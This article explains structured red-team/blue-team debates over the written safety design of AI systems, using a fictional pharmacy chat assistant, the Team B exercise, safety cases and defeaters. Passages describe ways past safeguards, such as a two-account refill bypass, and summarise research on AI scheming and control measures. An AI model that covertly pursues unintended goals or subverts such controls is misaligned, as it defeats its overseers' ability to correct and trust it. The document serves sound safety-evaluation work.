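# Red-team and blue-team debates for testing the safety design of an AI system

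## What a design debate is and where it comes from

A design debate is a structured exchange about the safety of an AI system. The designers of the system's safeguards defend them before judges, an opposing side argues that the safeguards will fail, and the judges decide. The two sides debate the written design, so nobody has to attack a live system, and the debate can happen before the system is finished. The format draws on military planning, intelligence analysis and competitive student debating.

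AI products often rely on more than one safeguard. A developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, add filters that block dangerous questions or answers, limit what the model can do with its tools, monitor how people use it, and have staff review doubtful cases. All the safeguards around a deployed model make up its safety pipeline. Designers usually justify the pipeline as a whole by arguing that one safeguard will catch what another misses. An opponent can dispute that claim without testing the system.

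Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to offer its customers a chat assistant that answers questions about medicines and orders refills of existing prescriptions. Its designers have trained it to decline requests for a diagnosis, put a filter on its answers about doses, capped the number of refills it can order in a day, and arranged for a pharmacist to review any order that a monitoring program flags as unusual. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on what the chain is worried about. A customer might misread an answer about doses. A stranger might get into a customer's account to obtain her medicines, which takes more skill and a different motive. A threat model is a statement of who or what might cause harm, and with what access, skill and resources. Without one, the two sides end up arguing about different threats, because almost any set of safeguards fails against an opponent with unlimited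 means.

### The parts of a design debate

The designers are the blue team and the attackers are the red team. Before the debate starts, the blue team hands over a fixed description of the pipeline, which it may not change until the debate ends. Otherwise it would answer every objection by promising a new safeguard, and the judges would never know which system they were judging. The two sides then take turns speaking. The judges belong to neither side and may also ask questions.

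A debate produces a record of findings. A finding is one alleged flaw in the design, stated so that the blue team can answer it and somebody can test it. For example, "No pharmacist works between midnight and six, and the design does not say what happens to an unusual order at two in the morning" is a finding, while "The monitoring is weak" is too vague to be one. The blue team can reply that such orders wait until six, the red team can ask what happens to a patient who needs the medicine at four, and the judges have something specific to rule on.

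The blue team's full position is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Noble Desktop's *AI Red Teaming and Assurance*, the course page of a commercial training company, describes the equivalent document as a claim, an argument and evidence that an oversight body can audit, and presents it as a step beyond finding problems. A vendor's syllabus carries little authority, but the distinction is useful because a team can attack a system for a month, fix everything that broke, and still have no argument that the result is safe. In a design debate, the red team tries to refute the safety case.

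### Arguing over a design and attacking the running system

"Red-teaming" now mostly means simulating attacks on a system rather than debating its design. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems, according to WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026). In the familiar form, a company authorises hackers to break into its network, move from one machine to the next and leave unnoticed. The practice has spread to AI. At the 2025 TrustCon conference, Columbia University's Technology & Democracy Initiative and Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming workshop on what students might experience as chatbots enter schools, which the organisers describe in Tech Policy Press' *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (2025).

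Red-teaming of this sort produces evidence about how the system behaves when testers do something to it. This evidence is strong, but it covers only the parts of the system that exist and the situations that the testers set up. The argument for also debating the design is mainly logical, and the pharmacy example illustrates it.

Suppose the design has no way to recall an order once the courier has left. Testers who work on a copy of the assistant, with no couriers attached, will never discover this. They can see that the assistant placed a bad order, and they will probably recommend a better filter. A red team that reads the design can ask the blue team what the chain does after a bad order goes out, which exposes the gap if the blue team has no answer.

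Testers miss false assumptions in a similar way. The designers may have assumed that the person typing is the person whose prescriptions are on file. A tester who logs in with her own test account makes that assumption true, so her tests won't expose it. But anyone who has looked after an elderly parent knows that families share passwords, so even a judge without technical training can see that the assumption is shaky.

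Another weakness is that nobody has planned what happens after an alert. Testers normally record a success when the monitoring program marks a suspicious order, but a pharmacist still has to read the alert, have time to act on it and have the authority to stop the order. The red team can use arithmetic to show that if the program marks four hundred orders an hour and one pharmacist is on duty, the safeguard provides little protection.

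There are at least as many problems that attacking the real system can reveal and a design debate cannot. A description of a system can be wrong. The pharmacy's design says that the assistant may order two refills a day. If the programmers wrote code that counts two refills per conversation, a customer can start a new conversation and order two more, and reading the design won't reveal this. Argument also cannot measure rates. The dose filter might miss one harmful answer in ten or one in a hundred thousand, and neither side can find out which by debating. A trained model also does things that no designer wrote into any document, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from a specification. An attacker can stumble on such behaviour, but a debate over the design would have no reason to mention it.

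Arguments can also mislead when a red team describes a failure that sounds convincing but could never happen. A successful attack on the running system rarely leaves doubt that the failure is possible.

### Debates between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) has a similar name but proposes a method for training AI systems, not a design debate. Developers often train an AI system by having people judge its answers, but this stops working when the answers are too complicated for people to judge. The paper proposes training systems to argue with each other. Two AI agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each trains to win as often as it can.

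The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the paper's example, two debaters advise someone on where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed all these considerations alone, but can follow them one at a time. Alice can't switch to Hawaii, because changing her answer would concede that her first one failed.

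Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical version. Replace the human judge with a quick computation *H* that says yes or no. If *H* answers a question *q* unaided, it can handle the problems that a computer solves quickly, the class known as P. If an agent may propose an answer *x* for *H* to check, the condition for a yes becomes

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*)

or "there is an *x* that the judge accepts". That covers the class NP, whose problems may be hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. Add an opponent who may reply with any *y*, and the condition becomes

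∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

Alice now wins only if she has a statement that survives every reply Bob could make. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to this condition. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

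A weak judge can oversee a debate about a very large problem because the debate follows only one path through the huge tree of possible arguments, and that path ends at a claim the judge can check. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on, until the dispute is about a single number, which the judge checks.

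The paper presents the complexity results as analogies and leaves open whether people and real AI systems behave as the results suggest. In its one small experiment, two agents argued over images from MNIST, a standard image data set, before a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. Their debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

A design debate has a different purpose from AI debate, which is a training method. Once the agents in an AI debate have learned to give honest answers, a developer can use their answers without running the debate. A design debate has to be held because the exchange itself produces the findings. Its debaters are also people with assigned roles, and the red team has no rival answer of its own to defend.

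A less obvious difference is coverage. One path through the tree is good evidence about the whole tree only when both players are close to perfect, as one game between two Go champions is evidence about the opening move. A red team of four people working for an afternoon is far from that standard. A safety case has the same logical form as the formula with Alice and Bob. It presents a design *x* such that, for every attack *y* within the threat model, the pipeline holds. The red team stands in for "every *y*", but it can raise only the attacks it thinks of. One good counterexample therefore refutes the blue team's claim, while a blue team that survives has shown only that its design withstood this red team. This is why a design debate has to pursue many findings, whereas the AI version needs only a single line of argument.

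Two rules carry over to design debates. Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if the material the agents reveal to the judge cannot be a lie, and the frozen design meets this condition because both sides quote from the same text. Just as a debater may not switch its answer to Hawaii, the designers may not patch the pipeline partway through the debate.

### Cold War red teams and Team B

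The US military helped popularise red teams during the Cold War, when it appointed "enemy" teams to challenge its strategies and expose weaknesses before a real enemy could, according to a WTOP report citing the World Economic Forum. Analysts of the period disagreed about how to represent an opponent. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts how two groups at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked on nuclear strategy, built competing versions of a "Cold War Game" in the mid-1950s. One group tried to express human behaviour in game theory tables but could not turn it into useful and accurate entries. RAND's social scientists built the other version, which universities and the State Department adopted.

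The military meaning of "red team" has stayed broader than the one in computer security. The *Red Team Handbook* (2012), a US Army manual from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, defines red-teaming as a way to avoid groupthink, tunnel vision, cultural missteps and "mirror imaging" (assuming that the adversary thinks as you do) in plans and operations. It quotes a report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which describes red teams as set up by an enterprise to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions. Red-teaming in this sense doesn't require a running system. The handbook also recommends the psychologist Gary Klein's "pre-mortem", an exercise in which a team supposes that the plan has already failed, works out how, and then tests the plan against that failure. A red team prepares for a design debate in much the same way.

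The closest predecessor of the design debate is Team A/Team B, a technique from intelligence work. The 2009 edition of the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* includes it among techniques meant to protect analysts from their own fixed ideas when information is incomplete and adversaries conceal what they are doing. Two teams present opposing cases orally and rebut each other, and a "jury of peers" questions them. A design debate shares these features. The main difference is that Team A and Team B each defend a reading of the same evidence, whereas in a design debate only the blue team has a proposal to defend.

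The technique shares its name with a notorious 1976 exercise. Mitchell (2006), a debating coach at the University of Pittsburgh, examined the exercise in *Team B Intelligence Coups*. George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, approved a contest in which two teams assessed the Soviet Union's military aims from the same secret data. Team A consisted of government analysts, and Team B of academics, retired officers and other outsiders. Team B concluded that earlier official estimates had consistently understated the Soviet threat. It predicted, among other things, that the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235.

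A wrong forecast does not by itself discredit the procedure that led to it. Mitchell's more interesting charge is that Team B broke the rules that make a debate worth holding. He takes these from the argumentation scholars Douglas Ehninger and Wayne Brockriede, who set out six:

1. Competing views enter a full and fair competition.
2. Each side first makes its best case and then faces the strongest attacks of an informed opponent.
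3. Nobody decides until both views have gone through this.
4. An outside party makes the decision.
5. That party weighs the arguments critically.
6. Both sides agree beforehand to accept the result.

The 1976 competition was not fair. One CIA official compared it to a high-school team playing the Redskins, with middle-ranking analysts facing ridicule from famous and forceful opponents. According to the CIA's official history, Team B abandoned the agreed formula and instead criticised the assumptions and methods behind a decade of estimates. Members of Team B then leaked secret material to the press before the exercise was over, which Mitchell interprets as making themselves judges of their own case. Stansfield Turner, a later head of the CIA, said the government analysts took extreme positions in self-defence because they expected the other side to do the same.

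Team B looked for evidence that the Soviets could detect submarines without using sound. It found none, but suggested that they might already have deployed such a system. A red team can always argue in the same way that an AI system's failure must be well hidden because the tests didn't find it. The blue team can't answer that argument, and testing can't settle it. This is the practical reason to require that every finding in a design debate be testable.

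Mitchell is critical of the exercise, as his title suggests, but it also had admirers. In the 1990s the defence analyst Frank Gaffney and the columnist William Safire both called for a new Team B. Paul Wolfowitz, who had served on the original one, argued in 1996 that policymakers were better off with two strongly argued positions than with a document that smoothed over the disagreement. His argument is reasonable. The problems in 1976 came mostly from weak enforcement of the rules. Mitchell points out that a judge at a debating contest can penalise a speaker who breaks the rules, and that intelligence exercises had no such remedy. The parts of a design debate that look like formalities, such as the frozen text and the independent judges, provide a way to enforce the rules.

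In 2005 a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction wanted contrarian groups to be "licensed to be troublesome", in a passage that the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies reprints. It added that they must do more than take a harder line than everyone else. For example, if the pharmacy's assistant has a filter so strict that a diabetic cannot reorder her insulin, that is also a safety failure. A red team will be tempted to ask for stricter filters every time, but if it never looks for failures of this kind, it leaves part of the threat model unexamined.

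### Builder and breaker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, introduced AI safety research's version of the two roles in a technical report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of translating between an AI system's model of the world and a human's. For example, a system might show people the predicted results of various plans, and one plan might lead to a future that looks good on the screen but is actually bad. The system's internal model may contain the truth, and the question is how to train the system to report it.

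ARC approached the problem by playing a game in which a "builder" tries to come up with a good training strategy and a "breaker" tries to construct a counterexample where the strategy works poorly. The report begins with a simple baseline strategy, goes through it step by step, and concludes that it is insufficient. Much of the rest describes further strategies and the counterexamples that defeat them.

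All this happens on paper, so the builder and the breaker need no trained system. ARC wanted a solution that would hold in the worst case, so the breaker only has to describe a situation that could arise, however unlikely. This suits basic research, where an easy refutation saves months of work on a doomed idea. It suits a pharmacy less well, because no product would survive a breaker who could invoke any conceivable misfortune. A design debate therefore holds the red team to the threat model. It also treats repairs differently. In ARC's game, a builder who has lost to a counterexample can propose a new strategy straight away, and the purpose is to improve the strategy. In a design debate, repairs wait until the judges have ruled, because a release decision has to refer to one particular design. Organisers have also built a tournament around a builder and a breaker.

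### Debates in AI safety courses

University courses have adopted parts of the format. In Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025), a seminar on AI safety and alignment, students held two debate panels in most weeks. A full panel had one presenter, two proponents and two critics, and lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The presenter summarised a research paper in at most eight minutes, the critics attacked it, the proponents replied, and after several rounds the rest of the class joined in. Critics were instructed to be specific and name the missing experiment instead of just calling the experiments unconvincing. Listeners scored the paper before and after the debate on the 1-to-10 scale that conference reviewers use.

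The Princeton panels have opposed sides, turns, a fixed text and a verdict, but they debate a research paper, so the critics ask whether its claims hold up and no one has to defend a whole pipeline. Some panels may have come close, because the reading list includes papers that propose a defence for language models and papers that report how such defences fail. A proponent of a single defence can still say that other safeguards would catch what it misses, while the blue team in a design debate has to name and defend those safeguards too. The before-and-after scores also need careful reading, because they show whether the debate moved the audience, and a skilful speaker can move an audience in the wrong direction.

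Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, reviewed AI safety teaching more widely, in a survey they call illustrative rather than exhaustive. The nine entries in its table, from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Tokyo and elsewhere, describe lectures, projects, essays, seminar presentations and case discussions, but no design debates. The course they taught in Japan partly resembles a design debate. Its thirty-five students worked in seven groups. In a typical session, the groups spent an hour on an assigned topic, presented their results and then took structured questions from their peers. For the final project, each group chose a topic and set out its risks, the people who might be harmed, the tests the group would run, the criteria for success and the reasons for its proposed safeguards, which is roughly what a blue team has to prepare.

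The results provide little evidence about whether this kind of questioning uncovers flaws. Tan and colleagues asked the 35 students what they had learned. Of the 19 who replied, 84% felt that they had at least somewhat achieved the course's aims in reasoning about ethics and safety. Nobody planted a known defect in a project to see whether the other groups would find it. Better evidence has to come from related practices: experiments in which judges hear opposed advisers and somebody knows the right answer, reviews of safety cases, and attacks on running systems whose defenders had predicted what would happen.

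## What the designers and the attackers each put forward

In a design debate, the blue team opens with a safety case, and the red team answers with specific reasons to doubt it. Engineers were writing safety cases and asking others to find fault with them long before chat assistants existed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 and that the practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

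### Claims, arguments and evidence

Under the UK Ministry of Defence definition that Feakins and colleagues use, the designers must make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe in one particular use and setting. They don't have to prove that it is safe in any other. An assistant may be safe for a customer who asks about her own repeat prescription but unsafe for a nurse on a hospital ward, and the pharmacy chain only has to defend the first use.

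*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a safety case as a tree of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of something observed or measured. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to justify the claim above it. For example, the pharmacy's designers may claim that their filter stops wrong doses, and offer a report on 500 wrong answers it caught as evidence. The designers then have to explain why those 500 answers resemble the mistakes the assistant will make with real customers.

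Designers often leave out the argument that connects their evidence to their safety claims. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, find this fault in published safety cases for advanced AI. In one template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of how the evidence supports it. They also complain that AI developers write the safety case too late. A developer who starts after building the system can only argue that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers can point to engine tests and also to decisions throughout development that made an accident less likely. The pharmacy can point to at least one such decision. Its assistant can only repeat a prescription that a doctor has already written, so nobody can use it to obtain a new medicine, even if the filters fail.

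Bloomfield and Rushby want each argument to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. The argument "We have dealt with wrong doses, stolen accounts and late refills, so the assistant is safe" is deductive only if nothing else can go wrong. The designers therefore also need to claim, with evidence, that the list of dangers is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a side claim. A red team should examine it early, because a single missing danger would break the argument.

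Evidence must also do more than agree with the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. Write *c* for the claim, ¬*c* for its opposite and *e* for the evidence. One measure of the weight of the evidence, which they take from Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | ¬*c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | ¬*c*))

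The weight is close to 1 for strong evidence, near zero for evidence that doesn't help the judges either way, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the designers wrote the 500 wrong answers themselves, with the filter's rules in mind. A good filter would have a probability of perhaps 0.95 of passing this test. A filter that fails on real mistakes would probably pass too, say with a probability of 0.90, so the weight is 0.05/1.85, or about 0.03. If pharmacists at another branch had collected the wrong answers from real conversations, a bad filter might have only a 0.10 probability of passing, and the same result would have a weight of 0.85/1.05, or about 0.81. In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend using actual numbers. Rough labels such as "low" and "high" are usually enough to expose a test that almost any system would pass.

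A long case is also weaker than its individual claims. If every step is deductive and the claims are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each claim that rests on evidence. With twenty such claims at 98% each, confidence in the top claim is about 67%. Judges should still be suspicious of a blue team that sums up its case in one percentage. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, which found that all twelve proposals it examined for calculating confidence in such arguments could produce implausible results.

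### The pharmacy's opening case

The blue team should first say what the assistant is for and what must not happen, because the judges can't assess a safeguard until they know what it has to prevent. The pharmacy's assistant serves adults who have an account with the chain, deals only with medicines they already take, and is not meant for emergencies.

The designers name three unacceptable outcomes: a customer takes a harmful dose because of something the assistant wrote, someone other than the patient obtains her medicine, and a patient goes without medicine she needs because a safeguard blocked her order.

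The designers next present their threat model, which can be very specific. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional developer concerned about a "novice" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The pharmacy's threat model instead includes a customer who misunderstands her medicines, a relative who knows her password, and a thief who has bought a stolen password and is willing to spend a few evenings on the attempt. The designers exclude the chain's own staff and professional hackers who break into its servers, and they state who is responsible for handling those threats.

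The safeguards below appear in the order they apply to a customer's message. The full design adds a filter on incoming messages to the four safeguards in the earlier sketch.

| Safeguard | Claim | Evidence | Residual risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input filter on each incoming message | Messages about an overdose or other emergency reach a person instead of the assistant | Pharmacists labelled 2,000 old messages, and the filter agreed with 98% of the labels | Emergencies that the customer doesn't mention |
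| Refusal training | The assistant does not diagnose or advise a change of dose | Testers failed to obtain such advice in 1,000 conversations | Customers who misread a correct answer |
| Output filter that compares doses with the official leaflet | No dose above the leaflet's maximum reaches a customer | The filter caught all 500 wrong answers in a test | Doses below the maximum that are still wrong for this patient |
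| Limit on refill orders | No patient receives more than two refills a day | Programmers tested the limit on the ordering system | Someone who builds up a supply over several weeks |
| Monitoring with human review | A pharmacist checks every unusual order before it leaves | A three-month trial at one branch | Orders by a thief that look ordinary |

Designers will be most tempted to leave the right-hand column empty, but someone in the chain has to accept or refuse these risks and can't do so without knowing about them. An honest list also saves time in the debate, since the red team gains nothing by announcing a weakness that the blue team has already admitted. The red team can still argue that the weakness is too serious to accept.

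The blue team then has to connect the five claims to the three unacceptable outcomes. The published example, from Clymer and colleagues, only partly helps because its argument depends on how much effort an attack takes. The developer in the example measures how long a red team needs to get around the safeguards and estimates how many real attackers would give up in that time. This could work for the thief with the stolen password, but not for the confused customer, who isn't trying to get around anything and may receive a wrong dose in her first conversation.

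The developer in Clymer and colleagues' argument also has time to react. It allows itself a month to respond to new signs of danger. In a simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit after somebody found a general way past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is difficult to make where a few requests can do serious harm. This is true of the pharmacy, so its designers have to show that the answers about doses are right the first time.

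Several claims in the same example, including the claim that the test requests represent what real attackers would ask, are supported only by the words "expert assessment". Expert assessment may be good evidence, but a red team might begin by asking which experts were consulted, what they looked at and whether any of them disagreed.

### Why the design has to stay fixed

A frozen design rules out promises of new safeguards and keeps the evidence relevant, because evidence applies to one version of a system. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a test procedure that engineers had validated thoroughly against the previous version of their product. If the requirements have changed since then, that validation does not cover the changed parts.

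The pharmacy could make the same mistake. Suppose the programmers tested the refill limit in March, and the chain replaced its ordering system in April. The test report is accurate, and the claim about the limit may still be true, but the report no longer supports that claim. The frozen file should therefore include the version numbers of the model, the filters and the ordering system. It should also include the staff rota, because pharmacists' working hours are part of the pipeline too.

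Some pipelines have to keep changing during the debate. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates the assistant and its filters every 24 hours to close newly found gaps. The blue team can then freeze the rules for making changes, and defend the claim that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the ones customers will encounter. Any freeze lasts only for the debate. Feakins and colleagues insist that engineers should keep revising a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system.

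### Three ways to attack a claim

*Eliminative Induction*, a 2013 paper by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the red team's reasons for doubt, which it calls defeaters, into three kinds. Its example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater gives a counterexample to the claim, such as Tweety being a penguin. An undermining defeater disputes the evidence, for instance by saying that Tweety is actually a bat. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but disputes that the conclusion follows, for instance because Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is too young to do so.

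All three work against the pharmacy's case. A rebutting defeater for the refill limit is "Unless the patient has two accounts". The chain bought a competitor last year, some customers have an account with each company, and the limit applies to each account separately. A patient with two accounts can receive four refills in a day, so the claim in the table is false.

An undermining defeater for the input filter is "But the pharmacists saw the filter's decision before they labelled each message". People tend to go along with an answer that is already in front of them, so the 98% agreement may be very weak evidence that the filter works. The filter could still be excellent, and the red team has shown only that the designers don't know whether it is.

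The trial of the monitoring program is open to an undercutting defeater, because its evidence is sound but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The records accurately show that a pharmacist checked every unusual order before it left. But the branch received only about ten such orders a day, all while a pharmacist was on duty. The chain expects hundreds an hour across the country, and nobody reviews orders between midnight and six.

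Telling the three kinds of objection apart is useful because they call for different replies. The blue team has to answer the two accounts by changing the design or making a weaker claim. It can meet the objection about the labels by having pharmacists relabel the messages without seeing the filter's decisions. For the objection about the trial, it needs either to gather new evidence from a busier setting or to restrict the claim to daytime orders at small branches. Bloomfield and Rushby use only two categories, and count a weakness as undercutting whether it lies in the evidence itself or in its connection to the claim. Three categories are better for a debate because they make it clearer what the blue team has to fix.

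Goodenough and colleagues build a theory of confidence on these doubts. They call it eliminative induction, an idea that goes back to Francis Bacon, and the method based on it is known as eliminative argumentation. In this view, a successful test increases confidence only if it removes a particular reason for doubt. Their example is a medical device with a keypad, whose designers claim that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. They list six detailed reasons to doubt this and find answers to four. They write the result as 4|6, or "four out of six", and warn readers not to treat it as a fraction or a probability. The two remaining doubts are that the people who tried the keypad may not have been typical users and may not have used it under typical conditions.

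A list of the remaining doubts is more useful than the count. A blue team could raise its count by inventing weak objections and refuting them, and a red team could lower it by splitting one objection into several. Goodenough and colleagues say that the second number is "not so interesting" and that the remaining doubts deserve the attention.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, give a procedure for handling doubts that fits a debate well. A reviewer may begin with a vague doubt, such as "I think there's something missing here". Somebody then investigates and either drops the doubt or sharpens it into a specific defeater. The defenders can refute the defeater, sometimes by finding a flaw in the reasoning behind it. If they can't, they have to change the case or the system, or openly accept the flaw as a small enough residual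 risk. Until one of these things happens, the claim under attack counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the tree. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to advanced AI systems.

One open question about a refill limit can hold up the whole case because the top claim is that the assistant is safe enough. If a patient can receive four boxes of sleeping pills in a day, nobody has yet shown that. The rule also allows the chain to accept the risk, provided that somebody puts their name to the decision.

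Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team search for defeaters and write a "countercase" arguing that the top claim is false. But they warn that a team working entirely alone may structure its argument so differently that many of its objections don't apply to the original case. They recommend that the team start from the designers' document and turn each claim into a possible source of doubt. In a design debate, the red team does this with the frozen text.

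### What a usable finding contains

Red teams can waste a lot of time on objections that nobody can answer. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) noticed that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for recording a defeater properly, and turned these into a form. The form covers which claim the defeater attacks, why it matters, who raised it, when and where the problem occurs, and what the designers can do about it.

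One of their examples is a small drone that has to avoid other aircraft. Its designers argued that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable, because one sensor can make up for another's errors. Filling in the form revealed an unstated assumption that the individual sensors are well calibrated. If they aren't, combining them can amplify the errors they share. The same concern applies to a pipeline of several filters.

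The form is long, and Gohar and colleagues have not yet studied how people use it in practice. A debate that lasts an afternoon can manage with five entries. Here is the finding about the two accounts:

- **Precondition:** the patient has an account with each of the two merged companies, and her prescription is on both.
- **Path:** she, or a relative who knows her passwords, orders refills from both accounts on the same day.
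- **Safeguard that fails:** the refill limit, which applies to accounts and not to patients. The monitoring program doesn't help, because each order looks normal.
- **Harm:** four refills of a sleeping medicine arrive at one address.
- **Test:** on a copy of the ordering system, create a patient with two accounts, place two orders from each, and see whether all four go through.

The judges use the precondition to check the finding against the threat model. If the attack required an employee to alter the patient's record, it would fall outside that model, and the blue team could have the finding struck out. The third entry is easy to get wrong in a pipeline with several layers, because the red team has to explain why the later safeguards don't catch the problem. A finding that an attack gets past the input filter is incomplete if the output filter would have stopped the answer.

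The path should stay general, because judges need to know that a relative could order from both accounts but rarely need instructions that a thief could follow. Clymer and colleagues face a more serious version of this problem, because in some fields the harmful requests are dangerous to share with a red team. They suggest using less dangerous substitutes, as long as the developer can show that the safeguards refuse the substitutes just as thoroughly as the real requests.

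A team can still fill in a good form dishonestly. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many minor defeaters and leaves out the serious ones, so that the case looks thoroughly examined. In an ordinary safety review, the designers often write the list of defeaters themselves, so they can easily do this. It is harder when a red team keeps its own list, though a red team that wants to look productive may also record many small findings.

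### Agreeing on a test before running it

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for settling whether a test is fair before the two sides run it, since the loser might otherwise say that it was unfair. The paper is concerned with "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The blue team argues that its control measures would hold even if the system tried to subvert them. The red team argues that they would not, and has to propose at least one way in which the system could cause an unacceptable outcome. A judge oversees the process.

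The red team begins with a list of safety properties that it expects the system could violate. For the most important one it proposes a set of tests and a strategy of attack. The blue team may then criticise the proposal as unfair, after which the judge rules on three questions:

1. Is the violation serious enough to invalidate the safety case?
2. Are the proposed tests a good way to find out whether it happens?
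3. Is the proposed attack fair?

If any answer is no, the red team has to make a new proposal. Otherwise it runs the tests, and the judge evaluates the results. If the safeguards hold, the teams go on to the next proposal. If they don't, the blue team has to improve them and a new round starts. The system can go into use once the red team has no more proposals that the judge will accept. The red team may keep making proposals after that, and if one is serious, the judge can have the developer pause or restrict the system.

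The pharmacy could use the same steps for its night-time gap. The red team chooses the property "no unusual order leaves the warehouse before a pharmacist has seen it". It proposes to place twenty unusual orders on a copy of the system at two in the morning and count how many the system approves. The blue team objects that this is unfair because an approved order stays on the shelf until the first courier arrives at six. The judge agrees that the violation would be serious but rejects the test, since approving an order doesn't send it out. The red team then proposes a test that follows each order until a courier would collect it. Neither side now has grounds to dispute the result, and the objection has also shown that the property holds only if a pharmacist sees each unusual order before the courier collects it.

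Balesni and colleagues say that nobody has tested the procedure extensively and that it will probably need changes. Unlike the designers in a design debate, their blue team improves its safeguards after every failed test. This fixes weaknesses sooner, but a change made after the fourth finding can invalidate the evidence from the first three.

The three rulings also give the judge a lot of power over what anyone can test. If the judge wrongly dismisses a violation as trivial, the red team has to move on and the flaw goes unfixed. The record should therefore include rejected proposals and the judge's reasons, so that somebody can return to them after an accident. Gohar and colleagues recommend something similar for safety cases, where they found that a later reviewer can learn as much from rejected arguments as from accepted ones.

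### How much the attackers may know

The red team has read the pharmacy's design, unlike a thief with a stolen password. This advantage makes the verdict safer, though the blue team may find it unfair, because a pipeline that withstands people who know exactly how it works should also withstand attackers who know less. Clymer and colleagues apply this reasoning in their example by giving the red team at least as much access and information as the attackers it stands in for. The red team may also attempt the harmful requests in any order, although a real attacker would need them in a particular sequence.

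Balesni and colleagues use the red team as a stand-in for an AI system, so its failure to find a way through is reassuring only if the red team is better at the task than the system would be. They know of no reliable way to show this, but in 2024 they thought it plausible because the red team could try again after a failed attack, while an AI system would probably get caught the first time. The red team could also read the company's security procedures, search the internet and get help from weaker AI systems that the developer trusts. These reasons become less convincing as AI systems become more capable, and Balesni and colleagues doubt that a red team can be better at the task than sufficiently capable ones.

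Full knowledge has a drawback. The red team will produce some findings that depend on facts a real attacker might not know, such as the exact order size that the monitoring program flags as unusual. The blue team will want to strike these out, and sometimes it should. But a former employee may know the number, and a patient thief may discover it by placing slightly larger orders each week. Each finding states its precondition, so the judges can decide whether anyone in the threat model could plausibly meet it.

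The red team should share less with the blue team than the blue team shares with it. Clymer and colleagues keep the harmful test requests away from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise build a filter that blocks only those requests. In a design debate, the blue team has to hear each finding to answer it, but it doesn't need to see the exact test cases before the test.

### What each side stands to gain

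Red teams also need a reason to try hard. If they work for the developer or own its shares, every serious finding delays a release they would profit from. Balesni and colleagues suggest paying the red team more for bigger flaws, not tying its pay to the company's success, and bringing in outsiders such as government institutes. Clymer and colleagues pay their contractors a fixed wage and a bonus for success, bar them from owning shares, and drop those who do much worse than their peers. Members of the public can take part too, but earn money only if they get past the safeguards.

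Money is only part of the problem, because building usually brings more prestige than breaking. People become known for designing a successful safeguard, but showing that a colleague's design fails may just annoy the colleague, and it earns little credit if everybody expects most designs to fail. Critics therefore tend to say "that won't work" and leave it there, because a proper finding, with a precondition and a test, takes hours of work for which nobody thanks them.

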